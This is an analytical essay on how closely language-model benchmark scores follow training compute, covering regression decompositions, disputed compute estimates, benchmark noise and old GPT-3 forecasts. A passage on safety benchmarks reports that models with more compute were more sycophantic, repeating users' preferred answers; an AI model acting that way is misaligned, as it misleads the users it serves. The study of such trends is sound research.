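In the full sample, the explained 53% breaks down into 32% for compute, about 18% for developer and about 3% for release period. Among the major developers, compute rises to 45%, while developer falls to 14% and release period is about 5%.

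A single curve through all 809 models, therefore, could well have a higher R² than compute's 32%, because it would also capture all the variance that compute shares with the other variables. But its R² can't exceed the full regression's 0.526, because removing variables from a least-squares regression never improves the fit. So any straight line in log compute would leave at least 47% of the variance in logit scores unexplained. Within one model family, by contrast, Ruan and colleagues found an R² above 0.9.

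The shares also come without standard errors. Huettner and Sunder suggest bootstrapping, or repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data. In their example, a wage regression on 850 German workers with an R² of 0.50, the most important group of variables explained somewhere between 14% and 20% of the variance in log wages. The language-model regression has a similar sample size and R², but many of its entries are near-copies, so its shares are probably less certain.

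### How the same paper gets to 80–90%

For the frontier claim, Mertens and colleagues add up the parts of a single model's logit score that come from compute, period, developer and residual, then calculate the fraction that comes from compute. That fraction is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. The calculation doesn't involve variance across models, so one model could score exactly what its compute predicts while hundreds of others scatter widely around their predictions, or the reverse. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the authors' own research group, says that scale alone explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, which a reader could easily mistake for an R².

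A deeper problem with the percentages is that log compute has no natural zero, so the share of a score attributed to compute depends on an arbitrary starting point. The coefficients imply that the published 77% and 88% use a starting point of about 10^17.9 FLOP. Starting at 10²² FLOP would give 52% for Llama 2 70B and 81% for GPT-4.5.

Comparing the two models avoids this problem because the starting point cancels out. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the logit rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, which is more than the whole gain. Release period contributed +0.7, developer +0.3 and the residual −1.3.

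### Two doubtful compute figures

The +2.9 depends on the LifeArchitect.ai estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, or 4 × 10²⁷, for GPT-4.5. The site's *Models Table* lists the model at 4.5 trillion parameters. Under the usual rule that compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, this implies about 150 trillion training tokens, ten times what DeepSeek used for V3. The *Models Table* also counts all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, but the rule uses only the active ones. If GPT-4.5 is such a model, this alone makes the compute estimate too high.

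Hardware evidence suggests a much smaller run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 40% utilization, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10²⁶. The outside estimate is 7 to 32 times higher. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and the outside estimate implies a run four times as large.

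Holding the published coefficients fixed, it is easy to see what a different figure does to the result:

| Compute assumed for GPT-4.5 | Source | Predicted score | Compute's part of the gain since Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10²⁷ | *Models Table* | 90% | 115% |
| 5.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, high end | 82% | 89% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, low end | 73% | 68% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from benchmark scores | 68% | 59% |

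Epoch AI's figure in the last row is partly circular, but the hardware estimates aren't. Using them lowers the 88% share to between 74% and 80% if we keep the paper's apparent starting point.

GPT-4.5's residual also hints that the higher estimate of its compute is wrong. A model that tops the table in its period has usually scored higher than its compute predicts, since that helps it get to the top. Llama 2 70B did, but GPT-4.5 has a negative residual under the higher estimate. With either hardware figure, its residual is positive. This fits the other evidence but doesn't prove the higher estimate wrong, because a model with enough extra compute could come first despite being inefficient.

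Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. In that version, the top model of the last period is DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%, and compute contributes +1.5 logits to its gain over Llama 2 70B. The paper lists the total gain as +2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but this must be a mistake, because going from 30.2% to 73.2% is a rise of only 1.8 logits. The individual contributions don't add up to either number. Compute's +1.5 is about four fifths of the correct total, so the frontier result still seems to hold.

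The rerun overstates DeepSeek-V3's training compute, putting it at 10^25.8 FLOP. DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion training tokens and 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Compute calculated from the active parameters is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and only counting all 671 billion gives a figure near 10^25.8. DeepSeek's chip-hours rule out the larger figure, because 2.66 million hours on H800 chips, running nonstop at peak 8-bit speed, would have produced about a third of it.

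With the smaller figure, compute contributes about +0.5 of the 1.8, or roughly a quarter, and the equation would predict a score of 31% for DeepSeek-V3, less than half its actual score. If the dataset treats other mixture-of-experts models the same way, it also overstates their compute. That could partly explain why DeepSeek comes out as the least efficient of the ten major developers, a strange result for a company known for cheap training runs.

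More compute was associated with higher top scores over these two years, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 80–90%. The pattern also changed soon after the sample ended. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model, and GPT-5 beat its predecessor on many tasks with less total training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. A regression on pretraining compute would attribute all of that gain to the residual or to a period effect.

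### Copies of the same base model

Because 770 of the leaderboard entries derive from only 211 base models, many models in the regression share a compute figure. Score differences between versions of the same base model can't come from compute, so they add to the unexplained variation and lower the share that compute explains. Popular base models also count several times, so a single unusually good or bad one can shift the slope. The standard errors allow for similarity among models from the same developer, but they don't fully account for shared base models, because two people who fine-tune the same Llama model count as different developers.

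The major-developer sample is less exposed to this because it drops the 687 models from everyone else. Mertens and colleagues attribute its higher compute share to the removal of idiosyncratic smaller developers, but having fewer copies could also be part of the explanation. Of the two figures, 45% is probably the better measure of how closely scores follow compute among separately trained models, though a regression with one entry per base model would be better still.

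Derived models also make the efficiency results harder to interpret. In the major-developer data, the least compute used to reach a score of at least 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But 10^21.4 FLOP is only enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model, and the figure excludes the compute used to train that larger model. With small developers included, the reduction is 8,000-fold, and knowing what each model started from would matter even more.

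### Developers that differ in size

The effects of developer and compute are hard to separate in this dataset, most clearly for the three groups of "other" developers, which Mertens and colleagues formed by average training compute. A variable that marks a model as coming from a developer of large models partly measures compute, so the Shapley method will attribute some of compute's explanatory power to it.

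Similarly, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no models in the lower half of the major-developer sample, so we can't compare a small OpenAI model with a small one from Meta. The regression can only estimate OpenAI's effect by assuming that the same straight line holds at every size and measuring how far OpenAI's models lie from it. An error in the compute estimates for those models therefore directly causes an error in the estimated developer effect.

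The assumption that one line fits the whole sample also looks doubtful. The slope is 1.10 in the lower half of the major-developer sample and 0.47 in the upper half, but the two should be equal on a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%. The true curve may flatten earlier than the sigmoid does, or the upper slope may be artificially low because the compute figures for closed models, which are all in the upper half, are poor. The regression doesn't show which explanation is right.

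The high R² in the two halves also does not mean much. In the upper half, the equation has twelve explanatory variables for 61 models. Twelve columns of random numbers would be expected to give an R² of 20% in a sample that small.

### How the range of compute sets R²

R² depends on which models a researcher happens to include, even if compute has exactly the same effect on all of them. Let β be the slope, s the standard deviation of log compute, and τ the standard deviation of the residuals in logits. If compute is the only explanatory variable, then

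R² = β²s²/(β²s² + τ²) = s²/(s² + (τ/β)²)

Take a slope of 0.8 and a residual spread of 0.8 logits. The formula becomes s²/(s² + 1), and only the spread of compute is left:

| Standard deviation of log compute | Range of compute in the middle 90% of models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 3.8 million-fold | 0.80 |
| 1 | about 1,950-fold | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | about 44-fold | 0.20 |

The ranges assume that log compute follows a normal distribution. In all three rows, the curve predicts a new model's accuracy equally well, with a typical error of about 19 points when it predicts 50%. Adding a batch of tiny old models to the data would raise R² from 0.50 to 0.80 without reducing that error.

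The data of Mertens and colleagues span a 1,321-fold range, which puts them close to the middle row. A study of frontier models alone would be nearer the bottom row, and its low R² could easily lead researchers to conclude that compute hardly matters. A study that included models with a few million parameters could report an R² of 0.8 or more from the same underlying relationship. R² values are comparable only between studies that cover similar ranges, and the size of the residuals is usually more useful.

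### The same regression on hard mathematics

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with 785 models on MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a competition mathematics benchmark. Compute still accounts for the largest share of the top models' scores, at 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. As with MMLU-Pro, these shares depend on the starting point. The gain from shared progress is larger, at 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the developer matters somewhat more.

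The scores are less consistent here because the prompts differed. The Hugging Face leaderboard's prompts included four worked examples before the question, while those for the 43 models the team added from Epoch AI's data included none. Those 43 are closed models and large open ones, so the difference in prompting coincides with differences in developer and compute.

Individual models also scatter much more on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro. The gap in compute efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles is 186-fold, against 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers trained specifically for mathematics. The formula above depends on τ/β, the scatter in units of log compute. If the residuals are roughly normal, τ/β is 0.63 on MMLU-Pro and 0.89 on MATH Level 5. For models whose log compute has a standard deviation of one unit, after allowing for developer and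 period, R² is then 0.72 on MMLU-Pro and 0.56 on MATH Level 5.

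## Which benchmarks follow compute closely and which scatter

Epoch AI also found wide scatter on MATH Level 5 when it compared the test with GPQA Diamond. Accuracy on MATH Level 5 rises by about 17 points per tenfold increase in training compute, against 12 on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI describes the MATH Level 5 trend as "much noisier". Some of the models it tested show how far scores can stray from both trends:

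| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% | – |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | – | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | – | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% | 39% |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 34% | 21% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% | 45% |

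Mistral Large used about 1.4 times the compute of Qwen2.5 72B, so the MATH Level 5 trend predicts that it would score 2.5 points higher, but it scored 37 points lower. Mistral Large's compute figure is a rough estimate, but even a tenfold error would account for only 17 of those points. The largest mismatch on GPQA Diamond between models above 10²⁴ FLOP is smaller. The trend predicts that GPT-4 would score 16 points higher than DeepSeek-V2, but it scored 9 points lower.

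Ten models have compute figures and scores on both tests, which allows a direct comparison. Straight lines fitted to their scores rise by 7.3 points per tenfold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond and by 10.6 on MATH Level 5, with typical residuals of 5.4 and 10.7 points. The MATH Level 5 line is therefore about one and a half times as steep, much as in Epoch AI's trends, but the scores have about twice the scatter. With only ten models, both slopes are uncertain, and their standard errors are 2.8 and 5.6 points. Epoch AI's slopes are steeper, probably because its data include newer models. Its commentary mentions some, such as DeepSeek-R1, that came out after these test results.

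In Epoch AI's tables, o1-preview has the highest score on GPQA Diamond, at 70%, and o1-mini has the highest on MATH Level 5, at 81%. Both scores date from autumn 2024. Leading models had passed 90% on both tests by the end of 2025, so neither now separates the strongest models well.

### Steepness and tightness

Scores can rise steeply with compute and still scatter widely around the trend. For the ten shared models, dividing the typical residual by the slope gives a scatter of 0.74 orders of magnitude of compute on GPQA Diamond and 1.0 on MATH Level 5. A typical model therefore scores as if its training compute were higher or lower by a factor of 5.5 on GPQA Diamond and about 10 on MATH Level 5. By the same measure, the regressions by Mertens and colleagues also showed more scatter on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro.

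Some studies instead report a rank correlation, which measures only how closely scores follow compute. It correlates the models' ranks by score with their ranks by compute. If each model scored a tenth of a point higher than the one trained with the next-lower amount of compute, the rank correlation would be a perfect 1, even though compute hardly affected the score. The advantage of a rank correlation is that it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

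### Four sources of scatter

The first cause of scatter is a small number of questions, as on GPQA Diamond, which has 198. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). On GPQA Diamond this is about 3.5 points for a model near 50%, and the residual is 5.4 points. The squared standard error is about two fifths of the squared residual, so chance could explain a good part of the scatter. It can't explain much on MATH Level 5, which has more than a thousand problems and a standard error below 1.5 points. The formula slightly overstates the scatter around a fitted curve because all models answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises the whole curve without adding scatter.

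A model's score also varies between runs of the same benchmark. In Epoch AI's repeated runs of GPQA Diamond, the standard deviation was between 2 and 3.5 points for most models and reached 4.3 for Qwen1.5 72B. Averaging several runs reduces this error, but not the error from having few questions.

Scores close to chance are a second source of scatter. With the slope from MMLU-Pro, accuracy on a four-option test rises by at most about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. At 5% of the way up the curve, where the raw score is 29%, the rate is only about 3 points. The standard error of that score on 198 questions is also about 3 points, so noise can easily hide the effect of ten times more compute. The curve is equally flat near the ceiling, but the standard error there is only about 1.3 points.

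Answer formatting can lower scores much further. Epoch AI's GPQA prompt requires a final line giving the letter of the answer, and a model that omits this line gets no credit. Yi-1.5-34B, from the Chinese developer 01.AI, scored 6%, while the older Yi-34B scored 16%. If Yi-1.5-34B's properly formatted answers were right at least as often as random guesses, no more than about a quarter of its answers were in the required format.

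Failures like these can make compute look more important than it is. A straight line fitted to the 20 GPQA Diamond models with compute figures rises by 10.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an R² of about 0.39. Without the two Yi models, the slope drops to 7.2 points and R² to 0.33, even though the typical residual shrinks from 8.4 to 6.2 points. Both Yi models are near the low end of the compute range, so their formatting trouble steepens the line and looks like an effect of low compute.

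The last source of scatter is training aimed at a particular skill, which probably explains most of the scatter on MATH Level 5. Competition problems have answers that a computer can check, so developers can train models on them at scale without a larger pretraining run. Google's updates to Gemini 1.5 Flash between May and September 2024 raised its MATH Level 5 score from 23% to 58%, but its GPQA Diamond score only from 41% to 49%. Google didn't publish compute figures for either version, but an update after four months probably involved little new pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini matched the full GPT-4o on MATH Level 5, at 48%, but trailed it by 9 points on GPQA Diamond. o1-mini scored 13 points higher than o1-preview in mathematics but 9 points lower in science.

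### Single tasks

Large benchmarks often combine dozens of smaller tasks, and scores on one task are harder to predict than the total. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether tasks that had improved quickly would keep doing so. It used the task scores DeepMind had published for several sizes of its Gopher model, and compared each task's gain from a small model to the 7-billion-parameter one with its gain from there to the 280-billion-parameter one. The correlation was about zero both for the tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection, and for those in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

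The result was hardly better for Google's PaLM, where the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variance in the gain from 62 to 540 billion. The author also found no correlation between gains up to Gopher and gains from Gopher to DeepMind's later Chinchilla. That comparison is less relevant to compute, because Chinchilla was a smaller model trained on more data with about the same compute as Gopher.

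Commenters raised several objections:

- Many MMLU tasks have only around 100 questions, so the standard error of one score can be 5 points.
- The smaller Gopher models scored close to chance, so their differences were mostly noise.
- All the tasks shared the same few models. A quirk in one model could affect every task, so 60 tasks didn't amount to 60 independent tests.
- Percentages squeeze differences together near 0% and 100%. The author repeated the Gopher analysis with logits and still found no correlation.

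The author replied that noise alone should produce a negative correlation. The middle model's score enters both gains, with opposite signs, so a lucky score there makes the first gain too large and the second too small. Suppose that each task has a true gain that is the same in both steps, that these gains have a standard deviation of v across tasks, and that each score has a random error of s. The correlation between the two gains is then

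(v² − s²)/(v² + 2s²)

If there are no real differences between tasks, this value is −0.5. It is zero only if v equals s, and the author thought it unlikely that the two would cancel exactly in one dataset after another.

However, true gains vary along an S-shaped curve. Suppose two tasks follow perfect sigmoids with β = 4, and three models are spaced a tenfold increase in compute apart. The first task's midpoint is halfway between the two smaller models on the log scale, so its scores are 12%, 88% and nearly 100%. The second task's midpoint is halfway between the two larger models, so its scores are close to 0%, 12% and 88%. The first task gains 76 points and then 12, while the second gains 12 and then 76, so the task that improves faster changes from one step to the next even though both follow compute exactly.

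Several commenters offered versions of this explanation, which does not require an exact cancellation. If the two true gains are unrelated and vary by 15 points across tasks, a random error of 5 points in each score produces a correlation of only −0.09 between the measured gains. The post is therefore good evidence that a task's latest gain poorly predicts its next one, but much weaker evidence against fitting a curve to a task's scores across many models.

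In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined whole curves for 46 tasks from an earlier set of controlled training runs, plotting scores against each model's loss on held-out text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 got worse with scale, reversed direction, showed no trend, were very noisy or improved in a sudden jump. To count as predictable, a task's scores had to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of loss. This test is strict for sigmoid fitting, because a task with a sudden jump fails it even though a sigmoid might describe that task well.

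The same benchmark can also behave differently in two sets of experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the runs with fewer answer choices but improved cleanly in another group's runs. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, showed no trend in the second group's runs, which Lourie and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of loss among the models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research on small training runs, concludes that better metrics can reduce the irregularity in task scores but not eliminate it.

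### Screening benchmarks for small models

Researchers who train small models have to find out which benchmarks work at that scale. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary language models, which predict the next token, with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. They trained ten model designs at five compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, and tested the best model of each design at each budget on eleven benchmarks.

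Accuracy on eight benchmarks rose with compute by well more than the standard error. WinoGrande, which asks which of two options a pronoun-like blank in a sentence refers to, stayed at chance, with an average of 50.8% even at 10²⁰ FLOP. BoolQ scores fell as compute grew. Scores on COPA, a test of cause and effect, rose, but it has only 100 questions and a standard error of 4.8 points, against at most 2 for the other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues calculated that if COPA were averaged with the first eight benchmarks, it would contribute about two thirds of the variance in that average, so they dropped it along with WinoGrande and BoolQ.

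For the ordinary models, the slopes differ widely among the eight remaining benchmarks. Between the smallest and largest compute budgets, accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, rose from 16.6% to 30.8%, or about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. Accuracy on SIQA, a three-option test about social situations, rose from 37.0% to 38.3%, or about 1 point per tenfold increase.

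This screening applies only to the range of compute it covered. GPQA Diamond would also have failed, since most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP have trouble beating chance on it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) includes both WinoGrande and COPA among the twelve benchmarks it uses to measure the general capability of much larger models.

### Truthfulness and safety benchmarks

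Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They collected scores for 26 chat models and had compute figures for 21 of them. They oriented each benchmark so that a higher score meant safer behaviour, then calculated the rank correlation between its scores and training compute.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with compute |
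|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | +0.92 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.83 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | +0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | +0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | +0.03 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on bias when facts are missing | −0.18 |
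| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

With 21 models, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.43 or below about −0.43 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The four rows from Discrim-Eval to MACHIAVELLI therefore give no clear evidence of a relationship with compute. MACHIAVELLI scores also barely differed between models. The sycophancy result is strong enough to count as inverse scaling in this sample, meaning that models with more compute did worse.

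TruthfulQA is surprisingly near the top. When it was introduced in 2021, the largest models tested were generally the least truthful. By 2024 it followed compute more closely than GPQA did, and Ren and colleagues concluded that it mostly measures accuracy. Newer training might explain the change among chat models, but TruthfulQA scores also had a correlation of 0.70 with general capability among base models, which had not gone through chat training.

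ETHICS tests whether a model recognizes what people consider right, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model does. Knowledge tends to grow with pretraining, and later training can push behaviour in either direction. This difference may explain much of the pattern, though Ren and colleagues warn against assuming so without checking the data. Later training doesn't fully explain the sycophancy results, because scores on that test had a similar negative correlation with general capability in base models.

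Small changes to a test can matter as much as its topic. The BBQ bias benchmark has ambiguous questions, where the right response is to say that the facts are missing, and versions with enough detail to answer. Scores correlated with general capability at +0.77 on the detailed versions and −0.37 on the ambiguous ones. The choice of metric made a similar difference in measuring calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

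The same study found a strong correlation on WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. It is negative only because the study counted more correct answers as less safe. The correlation of −0.91 on the biology questions means that models with more compute answered more of them correctly.

### Why averages are smoother

In the small-model experiments by Wang and colleagues, scores on four of the eight benchmarks fell at least once as the ordinary models' budget increased. The average across all eight rose with each increase, from 36.5% to 37.6%, 40.5%, 41.8% and 44.5%. A chance drop on one benchmark usually coincided with gains on others.

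Suppose a model's residual on each task has two parts. One part is shared by all tasks, for example because the developer has better data than most, and has a standard deviation of u. The other is specific to the task and has a standard deviation of w. If the parts are independent, the typical error of an average over k tasks is

√(u² + w²/k)

With a shared error of 4 points and a task-specific error of 12, the results are:

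| Tasks in the average | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 7.2 |
| 25 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 4.2 |

The first few tasks added to the average reduce the error most, and no number of tasks can bring it below 4 points. Suppose also that scores on every task rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and that the models' log compute has a standard deviation of 1. Compute would then explain 47% of the variance in scores on one task and 87% of the variance in the average of 25. An average can therefore have a high R² even when the errors on every task in it are large.

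The calculation assumes that task-specific errors are independent, which is unlikely for similar tasks. A model trained heavily on mathematics will probably score above the curve on every mathematics test, so adding more mathematics tests removes less error than adding tests of other skills.

Epoch AI measured how similarly benchmarks rank models by calculating the rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other), 0.68 for pairs in different categories and 0.73 overall. Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. It also swaps the two category medians in its methods note, apparently by mistake, since it describes agreement as higher within categories in its main summary.

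These correlations probably overstate how well benchmarks agree on models of similar strength. Some benchmarks cover models released years apart. For example, METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common. With five models, unrelated scores would have a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about once in 24 tries.

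A combined score can follow compute more closely than its parts do. Ren and colleagues reduced twelve capability benchmarks to a single score, PC-1, which captured 71% of the variance among chat models and 78% among base models. Among base models, PC-1 had a rank correlation of 0.965 with compute. Among chat models, the twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. If a single underlying capability produced all of that correlation, each benchmark would correlate at about √0.675, or 0.82, with the capability and at about 0.79 with compute. GPQA, which wasn't one of the twelve, had a similar correlation with compute, 0.77.

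Averaging has the same effect on curves that don't involve training compute. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team gave AI agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and tracked their scores over time. Scores on single tasks often stalled for long periods or jumped suddenly. Averaged over all tasks, they followed a sigmoid in log time with an R² of 0.998, and the fitting error fell steadily as the team averaged more tasks. The fit is so close partly because the team plotted each agent's best score so far, which can't fall, and because successive points came from the same runs, whereas each point in a pooled compute fit is a different model.

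The table below lists the benchmarks with evidence on both slope and scatter. The causes given are the most likely explanations, and only some come from direct tests. "Small runs" means the ordinary models trained with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, except for WinoGrande, BoolQ and COPA, where it means the average over all ten designs.

| Benchmark | Slope against log compute | Scatter | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
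| GPQA Diamond | About 12 points per tenfold increase above 10²⁴ FLOP | Moderate, about 5 points | Only 198 questions; formatting failures among weaker models |
| MATH Level 5 | About 17 points | Wide, about 11 points | Targeted training raises scores cheaply |
| LAMBADA | About 12 points in small runs | Narrow; rose at every budget | Many questions, and no options to guess from |
| SIQA | About 1 point in small runs | Large relative to the slope | Scores still close to the 33% chance level |
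| WinoGrande | Flat in small runs | No trend to scatter around | Models still at chance |
| BoolQ | Falls in small runs | Trend varies between experiments | Models too weak or too similar |
| COPA | Rises in small runs | Wide, with a standard error of 4.8 points | Only 100 questions |
| TruthfulQA | Rises | Fairly narrow, with a rank correlation of 0.83 | Mostly measures accuracy |
| CrowS-Pairs | No clear trend | Wide, with a rank correlation of 0.03 | Measures bias rather than ability |
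| Sycophancy | Falls | Moderate, with a rank correlation of −0.67 | Unclear; base models show a similar pattern |
| Average of eight benchmarks | About 6.5 points in small runs | Narrow; rose at every budget | Task-specific errors partly cancel |

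## Forecasts from GPT-3 checked against PaLM, PaLM 2 and GPT-4

In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden fitted curves to GPT-3's benchmark scores and estimated how much better larger models would do. Two follow-ups to the post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, compare the curves with results from Google's PaLM and PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. On average the later models scored close to the curves, but the predictions were too high for some categories and too low for others.

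### How the forecast worked

The scores came from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which tested eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained all eight on 300 billion tokens. That is far more text than the small models needed for efficient training, and barely enough for the largest. Finnveden expected a curve against model size to rise too slowly for this reason, and used loss as an intermediate step instead:

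1. Correct each score y for the chance level c, but with an estimated maximum m in place of 100%, which gives (y − c)/(m − c). Where human performance was known, Finnveden set m about 5 points above it. People score 94% on WinoGrande, so m is 99% and GPT-3's 77.7% becomes 0.57.
2. Average the benchmarks within each of eleven categories. The overall average then gives each category equal weight, so that arithmetic, with ten benchmarks, doesn't dominate.
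3. Plot the averages against the logarithm of each model's loss on held-out text, and fit both a straight line and a sigmoid from 0 to 1.
4. Convert loss into compute with a scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues.

For a loss of L, the cheapest combination of parameters and tokens under that law is

N ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2

D ≈ 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71

Compute is 6ND, or about 3.4 × 10²⁸ / L^22.9, where L is the loss. Because the exponent is so large, a 2% error in the loss changes the compute by a factor of about 1.6. Kaplan's paper also contains a second set of constants, which would have made the compute estimates two to five times higher.

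The method assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on benchmarks, even if one is small and was trained on a lot of text while the other is large and was trained on little. Finnveden was comfortable with this, arguing that loss predicts benchmark scores very well and that deviations on single benchmarks should average out.

Scores in most categories rose steadily and at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, a set of logic questions that people wrote to fool language models. On arithmetic and unscrambling, scores barely rose among the smaller models, then jumped among the larger ones. Finnveden thought that these were narrow tasks with a trick to them, and fitted sigmoids to their scores but not straight lines. On ANLI, only the largest model had begun to score above chance, so Finnveden didn't extrapolate it.

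The post estimated that near-maximum scores on the benchmarks as a whole would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden thought five or six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough, and that the sigmoid forecasts were more likely to be too low than too high.

### PaLM in 2022

Google published PaLM in April 2022. It has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added PaLM's scores to the old graph without refitting the sigmoids.

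| Category | Forecast from GPT-3 | PaLM's result |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (eight language-understanding tasks) | Steady rise | Above the curve |
| Common sense reasoning | Steady rise | On the curve |
| Reading comprehension | Steady rise | On the curve |
| Completing sentences and stories | Steady rise | Below |
| Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) | Steady rise | Below |
| Factual questions | Steady rise | Below |
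| ANLI | None | Large gain, roughly what a sigmoid would allow |

PaLM's average over all categories was right on the curve fitted to GPT-3. Finnveden didn't read much into this, because weighting the categories equally is arbitrary. Two years of better training methods should have lifted PaLM above the curve, so the result was slightly disappointing.

On WinoGrande, a sigmoid fitted to the published scores of the eight GPT-3 models predicts 88% or 89% for PaLM, depending on the variable used for the horizontal axis. PaLM scored 85.1%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), so the forecast was about 3 or 4 points too high.

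### From Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's

Some of these gaps depend on PaLM's position on the horizontal axis. Google didn't report PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's parameters and tokens. PaLM's split of compute between size and data was close to optimal under Kaplan's law, so the inferred loss put it at about its actual compute. GPT-3 was placed by its measured loss, which corresponds to only a sixth of the compute OpenAI used. The graph therefore showed PaLM with about 48 times as much compute as GPT-3, when it actually had eight times as much. This raised PaLM's predicted scores and could explain part of the shortfall in the three categories below trend.

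The Chinchilla study then showed that following Kaplan's law means training models on too little data for their size. Switching laws was awkward because the two studies measured loss on different text and split it into tokens differently. Chinchilla's formula also has a loss floor of 1.69, which Kaplan's lacks. For the 2023 update, Finnveden used Kaplan's law to convert each GPT-3 model's loss into a number of parameters and tokens, then put those numbers into Chinchilla's formula. For PaLM, Finnveden used the actual numbers of parameters and tokens.

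With Chinchilla's constants, PaLM's loss is 0.234 above the floor, with 0.042 due to its limited size and 0.192 due to its limited data. The least compute that could reach that loss is 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP, using a model with about 35 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. PaLM used 3.6 times as much compute, so Chinchilla's law places it 0.56 units further left on a log₁₀ compute axis.

Adjusting only PaLM's compute for its shortage of training data would nearly eliminate its miss on WinoGrande. A sigmoid fitted to GPT-3 scores against actual compute predicts 89% at PaLM's actual compute and 84% at its adjusted compute, and PaLM scored 85%. But GPT-3 was short of data too. The same formula lowers the compute of the largest GPT-3 model from 3.2 × 10²³ to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or by 0.47 orders of magnitude. When every model is adjusted, the prediction for PaLM is 88%, so most of the miss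 remains.

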